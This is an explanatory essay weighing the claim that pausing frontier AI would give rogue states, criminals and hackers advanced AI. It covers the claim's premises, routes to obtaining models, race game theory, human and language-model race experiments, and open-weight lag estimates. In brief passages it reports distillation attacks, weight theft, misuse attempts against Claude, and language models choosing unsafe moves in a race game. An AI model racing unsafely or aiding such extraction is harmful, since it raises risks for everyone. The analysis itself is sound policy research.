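# If leading AI developers stop, will rogue states, criminals and hackers get advanced AI? The argument and its evidence

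## What the argument says and what it assumes

One of the most common objections to halting AI development is that if the most careful developers stopped, others would carry on, and dangerous abilities would end up with authoritarian governments, rogue states, criminals and hackers. Heads of AI companies and the president of the United States make this argument. In this debate, a halt means that developers would stop training more capable models, but people could keep using existing ones.

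The objection consists of several claims about what other developers would do, how fast they could do it, who would get the results, and whether careful developers do any good by continuing to develop advanced AI. Some of these claims could be true and others false.

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the most guarded version of the argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, considers a developer that pauses to put safety measures in place while others keep training and releasing models without strong protections. Anthropic writes that the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not arisen yet, but thinks it likely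 enough to prepare for. The company dropped an earlier pledge to pause for this reason. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first concerns hostile actors getting AI, and the other two would count against a halt even if there were no such actors. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt that safe AI was possible, presumably even with authoritarian states still building, so even he does not treat the argument as decisive on its own. He favors pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier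 development without stopping it. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had written that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Donald Trump used the same reasoning against pacing itself. Asked on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*. Anthropic weighs the danger of stopping against the danger of going on, whereas Trump sees almost no danger in going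 on. His former AI adviser David Sacks took a different view of single companies, and The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him telling developers that they needed nobody's permission to slow down.

The argument is older than these models. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman replied that a pause "gives the bad guys six more months to catch up" and compared it to delaying the Manhattan Project, according to Fox Business' *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says*. Half a year later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the letter's organisers had failed to get a pause and that the work was still advancing rapidly.

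### What there is to get hold of

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data, along with many practice tasks, through a program that adjusts itself until it performs well. The computing power needed to train and run a model is called compute, and models fairly reliably become more capable with more of it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes the "scaling laws" that he and his co-founders helped to document, under which models improve predictably at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. An actor without a large number of advanced chips therefore has trouble reaching the frontier unaided, even if its engineers are very clever.

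Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for abuse and close accounts. Other developers publish their weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back.

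Developers can also obtain some of a model's ability without access to its weights, through distillation. They send a strong model large numbers of questions and train another model on the answers. The copy is usually imperfect, but it can cost far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

### Four premises

Call the developers at the frontier leaders, those who reach the same level later followers, and the time between them the lag. To get from "the careful developers stop" to "the world is more dangerous", the argument has to assume four things:

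1. Others go on.
2. They reach dangerous capability soon, without the leaders.
3. The capability passes from them to hostile actors.
4. Leaders who go on reduce the harm.

Without premise 1 there is no one for the capability to come from, so the argument applies to a unilateral halt, by one company or country, and much less to a joint halt that several agree on. People often confuse the two. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause proposes a mutual, enforceable agreement with China, and an opponent keeps answering that America cannot pause unilaterally. Someone may reasonably doubt that China would sign or comply, but that is a different objection and needs its own evidence.

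Experts have disagreed about premise 1 from the start, even for a unilateral halt. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Newsweek in 2023 that China was not going to slow down. In the same article, Wendell Wallach of the Hastings Center said that an American pause could strengthen people in China with similar worries, and that Beijing might impose its own halt. Both predictions were untested because no leading developer had stopped.

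A leading developer can also limit the damage if premise 1 turns out to be true. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which a company moves its staff to product work and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), then resumes training if others fail to join. The company would lose some of its lead, but only a limited amount.

Premise 2 is about whether followers can advance without the leaders, as well as how fast they advance. A halt by the leaders slows everyone if followers advance mainly by copying them, but it slows only the developers who stop if followers would reach the same point on their own a few months later.

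People most often leave out premise 3. If a company in Shanghai or Paris catches up with the leaders, a ransomware gang gets access to its AI only if the company publishes its weights, has them stolen, or sells access without much care about who is buying. The premise is unnecessary when the follower is itself the hostile actor, as in the fear of China.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it sounds like a restatement of the others. Even if hostile actors will get dangerous AI anyway, that gives careful developers a reason to build it too only if their doing so makes the outcome less bad. Amodei argues that well-made AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and that a responsible company can pull the rest of the industry towards better practice. Scott Alexander, who is among the people who fear AI most and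 would like a global pause, makes a related case. The blogger thezvi summarises it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* as the view that a global pause probably won't happen, and that in many of the scenarios that turn out well, safety-minded people were still inside the companies when it failed to happen. thezvi rejects the conclusion, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

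Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which weighs against premise 4. Leaders show what is possible, and followers can distil the leaders' models. So the argument holds only if leaders add more to safety than they add to the danger.

A hypothetical timeline shows the tension between premises 2 and 4. Suppose the leaders would develop a dangerous hacking ability at month 0, and a follower would match it and publish the weights at month 10. Criminals then get the ability at month 10, after defenders have had ten months to use the leaders' models to find and fix vulnerable software. Now suppose the leaders halt just before month 0, and the follower, with nobody to copy, needs until month 18. Criminals get the ability eight months later, but defenders get it on the same day and lose their ten-month head start.

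Which is better depends on how much repair work defenders would do in those ten months, and on what everybody does with the extra eight. If the follower didn't need the leaders and would have arrived at month 10 regardless, the halt causes no delay and the argument is at its strongest. If a thief would have taken the leaders' weights in month 1, defenders would have lost most of their head start anyway, and the argument is close to its weakest. In this example, the halt doesn't help criminals get the ability *sooner*. It would do that only if it sped the followers up, perhaps by sending them the leaders' customers, investors or staff.

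### Three different fears

"Bad guys" covers very different people, and the argument changes with them.

Trump's fear is that China overtakes the United States. Vice President JD Vance spoke of an AI arms race, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes Amodei's view that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Ackman's bad guys also belong here, because he wrote that America's enemies were working on their own OpenAI. This fear depends on premises 1 and 2 but not on premise 3, since China trains its own models. It requires a stronger form of premise 2, because the follower must pass the leader, which it can't do during a halt shorter than its lag unless it also speeds up. Premise 4 becomes a claim about power, that an American lead makes the world safer than a Chinese one would. Someone could accept that claim while thinking little of AI companies'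 safety work.

A second fear is that a rogue state such as North Korea gains a strategic weapon, for example an AI system that can cripple another country's networks or fill the gaps in a biological weapons programme. This fear depends on all four premises. Somebody has to build the model, and the rogue state has to obtain it and turn it into a working weapon, which for anything physical still takes materials, laboratories and people. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* extends this fear to joint halts, arguing that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not deter North Korea and that an AI treaty would do no better. This is an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on the nuclear record.

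Criminals and hackers want better tools for what they already do. In their case, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 need to hold only weakly, because it is enough for one developer anywhere to publish a capable enough model. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available. A gang that already breaks into hospitals with stolen passwords may gain a little or a great deal from a new model, and we can't tell which from its success before AI. A halt also leaves every existing model in place, so it could at most affect the next increase in what criminals can do.

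A politician can persuade people of the argument by talking about hackers and then apply it to China, or do the opposite. But evidence that China is close behind does not show that gangs will benefit from a halt, and a rise in AI-assisted fraud does not show that the United States would lose its lead if it paused for six months.

### Five routes to a capable model

An actor can build a capable model, download, distil or steal one, or use a service that someone else runs. The actor's money, chips and skill largely determine which of these are realistic.

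| Route | North Korea | A ransomware gang | A lone hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Very unlikely at the frontier, for want of advanced chips; smaller models are possible | No | No |
| Download | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the largest models need rented hardware |
| Distil | Plausible, through false accounts and with moderate compute | Possible, but rarely worth it when downloads are free | On a small scale |
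| Steal | Plausible: the state runs skilled hacking units | Only if security is poor, or by buying from a thief | Unlikely, except for an insider |
| Use a service | Yes, through front companies and false identities | Yes, with disguised requests or stolen accounts | Yes, in the same ways |

A ransomware gang, which locks up its victims' files and demands payment, has much the same options as a hacker working alone, but more money to spend. States differ from both mainly in their ability to steal models. Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of weights for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and protection even against users backed by top-tier states for models that could speed up whole fields of research.

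Such protection may not exist. In a post explaining the policy, Anthropic (2026) cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable attackers' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". RAND was referring to the strongest cyber powers, and North Korea may be less capable than they are. Still, a leading developer that keeps building AI cannot promise that hostile actors won't obtain its models.

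### Would a halt shrink the supply?

Rogue states, gangs and hackers can hardly build frontier models themselves, and every other route to advanced AI depends on a model that someone else has built. This suggests a counter-claim, that fewer new frontier models would leave hostile actors with less to take. A leading developer that has stopped training has no stronger model for a spy to steal, a rival to distil or a criminal to rent under a false name.

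Some reported cases fit. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* reports that Anthropic says it disrupted attempts to use Claude for biological weapons research, missile and armed drone software, and a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukraine. Anthropic also said that Chinese AI companies had tried to extract capabilities from its models. In each case the people involved turned to a leading developer's product, though some were presumably working for states with their own AI programmes. But Anthropic caught these attempts and chose to publicise them, so they are little evidence of how many others it missed or what the same people would have used without Claude.

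The obvious reply is that they would have used an open-weight model. Developers who publish their weights would still supply anyone with an internet connection, and no one could monitor the users or cut them off. If only careful companies halted, the best-guarded models would be gone while unguarded ones stayed available. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues similarly that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks if it also lets anyone publish any open model they like, whatever the government decides. A halt that leaves out open-weight developers would also fail to deal with those risks.

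The reply is a good one for downloadable models, which are what gangs and lone hackers can most easily use. It is a weaker answer to the fear of a rogue state, which might want the best model and be able to steal it. The reply also assumes that open-weight developers would keep improving their models at much the same rate with no leaders ahead of them. If much of their models' ability comes from distilling the leaders' models and following their methods, a halt would also affect the supply to criminals, after a delay. If not, the supply would continue and criminals would lose very little.

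## Game theory and laboratory games: when does it pay to stop?

No leading developer has stopped, so researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to study what rivals would do if one did. They write down what each developer or country wants and how their choices combine. Then they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. This method can't predict what China would do, but it shows what someone has to believe about the stakes to conclude that rivals would go on anyway. It also shows whether the leader should then go on too.

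### More rivals and closer rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. The paper calls e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

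A team that cuts safety slightly raises its chance of winning, but also risks causing a disaster in a race it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance when every team chooses s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams (or full safety, if the formula gives more than 1). With μ and e both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which means 80%. With more teams, each is less likely to win by playing safe, so it has less to lose by taking risks. More enmity also raises the danger, and less enmity lowers it. If e is halved, two teams take no risks.

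When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and the further it is ahead of the second-place team, the more careful it can be. Overall, making capabilities public increases the danger. For two teams with μ and e both set to 1, it raises the average risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. More teams generally mean more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make it more likely that the winner is a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

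*To regulate or not* (2019) reaches a similar result about the number of teams using a different model, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. The larger the group, the more likely it is to contain at least one team that ignores safety, and that team wins the race.

When a developer halts, one fewer team remains, which on average makes the others safer, but the effect depends on which team leaves. Suppose three teams have public capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, with e = 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader drops out, the remaining two are only 0.1 apart and the risk rises to 90%. If the second team's capability is 0.8 instead, the leader's departure cuts the risk from 90% to 60%. So the model supports the objection to a unilateral halt when the leader is far ahead and the teams behind it are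 close together, and contradicts the objection when the top two teams are close.

The model limits how bad a disaster can be. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model sets every firm's payoff after a disaster at 0. Losing to a hated rival is also worth 0, so no team fears a disaster more than losing to such a rival. A government that thought AI might kill everyone would presumably fear the disaster more.

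### A choice between pausing and racing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that ceiling. They argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.) In their model, two states compete for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. Four quantities describe the situation:

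- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. At 0 the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is counted in units of a safe win, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how much luck there is in the race. When it is low, the more capable state almost always wins.

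Each state chooses once between pausing (s = 1), which carries no risk, and racing (s = 0.85). A state that races gains 0.15 on a rival that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary a good deal, so the figure is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

A state's expected payoff is:

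P(win) × [s_own − (1 − s_own) × C] + P(lose) × [s_rival × (1 − W) − (1 − s_rival) × C]

The first bracket is the state's payoff if it wins, which is the prize if its AI is safe, minus the damage C if it isn't. The second is its payoff if the rival wins, which is any share left for the loser, minus the same damage if the rival's AI escapes control. C appears in both brackets because a catastrophe harms both states, whoever caused it.

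Depending on the four quantities, the model has four possible outcomes:

- Preemption: both states race, because each fears losing more than it fears a catastrophe.
- Trust: both would rather pause together than race together, but each will pause only if it is confident that the other will.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the follower races.
- Safe Harmony: both pause without needing any assurance.

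Roussel and colleagues map where each outcome occurs. One map shows a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). At the point on this map where the leader's gap Δ is 0.2 and C is 2, if both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), or 88% (e here is the mathematical constant). If only the follower races, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the leader's chance drops to 62%.

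A state that wins by racing can expect 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55. Losing to a racing rival is worth −0.3, and losing to a pausing rival is worth 0. The payoffs then look like this, with the leader's first in each cell:

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing whatever the follower does (0.88 against 0.53, or 0.51 against 0.45). The follower does better by racing whatever the leader does (0.21 against 0.12, or −0.20 against −0.26). The outcome is therefore Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races.

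### Why the leader pauses although the follower races

Opponents of a unilateral halt warn that if one side stops, the other will take advantage. The follower does so in the model, where it keeps going after the leader pauses and raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. But a leader that rates the harm of losing control at 2 should still pause, because the lower risk of catastrophe is worth more to it than the extra chance of winning. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins. If the leader pauses, a catastrophe can happen only if the follower wins, and the chance falls to just under 6%. Premise 1 can therefore be true without giving the leader a reason to continue.

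The result holds only for some values of C. With the same gap, both states race if C is below about 1.35. Above that the leader pauses, but the follower joins it only if C is above about 3.6. If the states are level instead, Subversion disappears. They race if C is below about 1.6, and between about 1.6 and 8.9 the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

The follower joins the pause sooner if the prize (W) is smaller or the race is less predictable (a higher σ). If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower joins at about 2.2 instead of 3.6. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, it joins at about 1.6, and both states would pause at the point in the table.

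The model's definition of a pause is its weakest part when applied to a halt. A pausing state gives up a fixed 0.15 of its lead, however long the pause lasts, and in return its AI is perfectly safe. It still has a 62% chance of winning against a racing rival. This is closer to pacing than to a halt, during which the leader's chance of winning would keep falling. Roussel and colleagues list the single, simultaneous choice among the model's limitations. They expect that in a longer game, pausing would make sense until extra safety was worth less than acting before the rival. A leader that could also resume if the follower didn't join, as in a conditional halt, would risk less than the leader in the table.

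A government's choice also depends on how high it believes C is. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes between 2023 and 2025. But a president who calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax believes C is near zero, and in the example above a state with that view races.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as there is no concrete evidence of it. They also question whether both states want the same prize, since China does not yet appear to them bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that a race could lead to war, a danger missing from Roussel's model, because each side would fear being overtaken and neither could measure the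 other's AI the way it counts missiles.

### The incentive that comes from believing oneself safer

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe restrains nobody. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means AI that can do every cognitive task people can. Write V for its value, I for the investment, p for the probability that it turns out safe and D for the cost of ruin, which falls on both players. In a winner-takes-all race, the payoffs are:

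- for the player who deploys first, L = pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the player who comes second, F = −(1 − p)D

The ruin term (1 − p)D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is. With p = 0.9, I = 0.2 and D = 3, going first is better once V exceeds 0.22, although a player with no rival would lose by deploying if V were below 0.56. Tan calls the range of V between these two values the "suicide region" and shows that it widens as D grows.

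The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival deploys at the same moment and just as dangerously, so a player gains nothing by holding back. The comparison leaves out a world where neither deploys, or where the leader uses a long lead to make its system safer. In Roussel's model a leader that pauses does reduce the chance of catastrophe, which is why C matters there while D doesn't matter in Tan's. Tan does allow that a leader could ignore the pressure and take the time it needed if it could verify that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time. Which model is the better guide therefore depends a lot on the length of the lag. But a follower that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

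Tan then lets the players differ in safety, or at least in their own eyes. Suppose a developer thinks its AI would be safe with probability p_self, and its rival's with probability p_rival. If it goes first, it expects

L = p_self·V − (1 − p_self)D − I

and if the rival goes first, it expects

F = −(1 − p_rival)D.

Subtract the second from the first, and the two whole D's cancel, but the parts multiplied by the probabilities remain:

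L − F = p_self·V − I + D(p_self − p_rival)

The last term is an extra incentive to race, which Tan calls the saviour premium. With V = 1, I = 0.2 and D = 3, a developer that rates both sides at 0.9 gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 by going first. If it rates itself at 0.9 and its rival at 0.7, it gains a further 3 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.6, for a total of 1.3.

The premium grows with D, so the developers most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than the others. With these numbers, a developer would want to deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing to it, because it would then lose 0.5 by going first but 0.9 by letting the rival go first.

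Each side can believe it is the safer one. If two developers each put their own chance of a safe result at 0.9 and the other's at 0.7, both see a gain of 1.3, and at least one of them is wrong. Both may turn out to be wrong, because hurrying could lower the winner's real chance of a safe result. A drop from 0.9 to 0.7 would triple the risk of ruin, from 10% to 30%. Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as people who have justified their part in the race this way.

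The saviour premium is premise 4 expressed in algebra, and it isn't always a mistake. If somebody is certain to deploy, and one developer really is safer, it's better for that developer to go first. But a developer that overrates its own safety has the same incentive, so its confidence is no evidence that it is right. Someone outside the company would have to measure how safe each developer is. Tan would also weaken the incentive by sharing the prize. In the symmetric model, guaranteeing the second player half the gains would remove the advantage of going first.

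### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an AI race game. It belongs to the same family as the game in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), where teams choose at every step whether to follow safety precautions, and those that ignored them lose their gains if a disaster occurs.

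Of 471 people recruited online, 340 finished the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other person's. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid a little more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever got furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

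In a race of the expected length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would share the prize and earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points with the 10% maximum, but only 7 with the 90% maximum. Even with the 90% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize and raise their expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

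From the second round on, people chose Unsafe in 64% of rounds with the 10% maximum and in 56% with each of the higher maximums. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. People's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict how they played either. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results had come in.

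The more interesting findings come from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, has weaker support. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

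The stakes were tiny, with a bonus of at most £5 for the whole session, and the 56% is not an estimate of how often a company would cut corners. The setback hit only the winner, so a reckless player endangered nobody else, whereas in the models the catastrophe is shared. Players also could not stop, since their slowest option was to advance safely. Their habit of matching each other's moves, which earlier experiments on repeated cooperation games had also found, could plausibly carry over to bigger decisions. If players match caution as well as recklessness, that gives some support to Wendell Wallach's suggestion that an American pause could strengthen people in China with similar worries. The support is slight, because Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their analysis shows an association between one move and the next, not a cause.

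### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 records of play from each of seven language models with the human data from the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People did not follow this pattern, which is roughly what the points reward.

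When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, the models' share of Unsafe moves rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points. They also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. The results show no steady rise with the number of rivals, but they aren't a clean test of the prediction by Armstrong and colleagues, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed.

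It's also unclear how well language models follow such a game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The results of simulating an AI race with language models are therefore likely to depend heavily on the choice of model and the wording of the instructions.

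### Criminals, theft and copying

Every player in these games is a developer or a state running its own race, and no one steals a model, downloads one or rents one under a false name. The catastrophe is an accident that happens to the winner, not something a third party does with the winner's product. We can therefore learn something from these games about the fear that China will overtake the United States, but very little about rogue states, criminals and hackers. A ransomware gang's access depends on when somebody publishes a capable enough model, which may be months after the race is over. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing state might go on to build its own superintelligence, but they end their game as soon as one state has it, which is where a model of the criminal threat would have to start.

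Theft is easier to include in Roussel's model. If a rival can steal the prize, the race is no longer winner-takes-all, and W is lower. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A lower W makes pausing more attractive to both states, so a developer that can't protect its weights has less reason to race, even without counting the harm a thief might do.

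Accounting for copying could change the results most. In the worked example, a follower that races while the leader pauses gains 0.15, whether or not it has anyone to learn from. Suppose half of this progress would have come from studying and distilling the leader's newest models. Without them, the follower gains only 0.075, and the leader's chance of winning rises from 62% to 78%. With the prize, the risk and the original gap unchanged, the follower's payoff from racing falls from 0.21 to 0.122, barely more than the 0.119 it would get by pausing.

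## How far behind the followers are

In the race models, researchers choose how far ahead the leader is. To estimate the real lag, they give a follower's model a set of tests and find out when a leader's model first did as well. Recent estimates mostly fall between two and eight months. Most of them compare closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, with open-weight ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these figures also give a rough idea of how far behind China is.

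### From test scores to months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Raschka measures a model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. For Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, the lag was 95 days. For K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model, it was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lags are longer.

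The lag is shortest on the day a follower releases a model, so measuring it then understates the average. Moonshot had scheduled the release of K3's weights for 27 July. If no better open-weight model appeared in the 100 days before K3.1 Pro, the lag grew from 95 days to 195 and averaged 145, or almost five months.

In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, the research organisation Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests), and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This rule shortens the lag somewhat, because a leader that is ahead by less than the margin of error counts as level. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven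 months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

### One model, three different lags

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months.

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ by fitting test results to a formula in which the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). It reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times V4's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would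 succeed about 7% of the time.

Scores on individual benchmarks help to explain the disagreement with DeepSeek:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
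| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

In competition mathematics both models are close to a perfect score, so the test can't separate them. The gap is much wider on PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private. Scores on public tests can be inflated, either because developers prepare for them or because the questions turn up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

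The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched models four months older on the short tasks. On the main simulated network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On the short tasks, it put DeepSeek V4 five months behind, while other testers' estimates for V4 are two and eight months.

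### Kimi K3 as a test case

Until Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and it beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". The remaining gap was a couple of weeks, according to the headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

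AISI and CAISI then jointly tested K3's hacking ability for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of these into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 turned none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

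We can't convert K3's zero out of 41 into months, because we can measure a lag in months only once the follower has reached the same level. This matters especially for hacking, where in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking.

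K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag at release than K3, but users don't seem to have noticed much difference. On Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, K3 ranked 22nd and K3.1 Pro 29th in mid-November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Their scores were within the margin of error.

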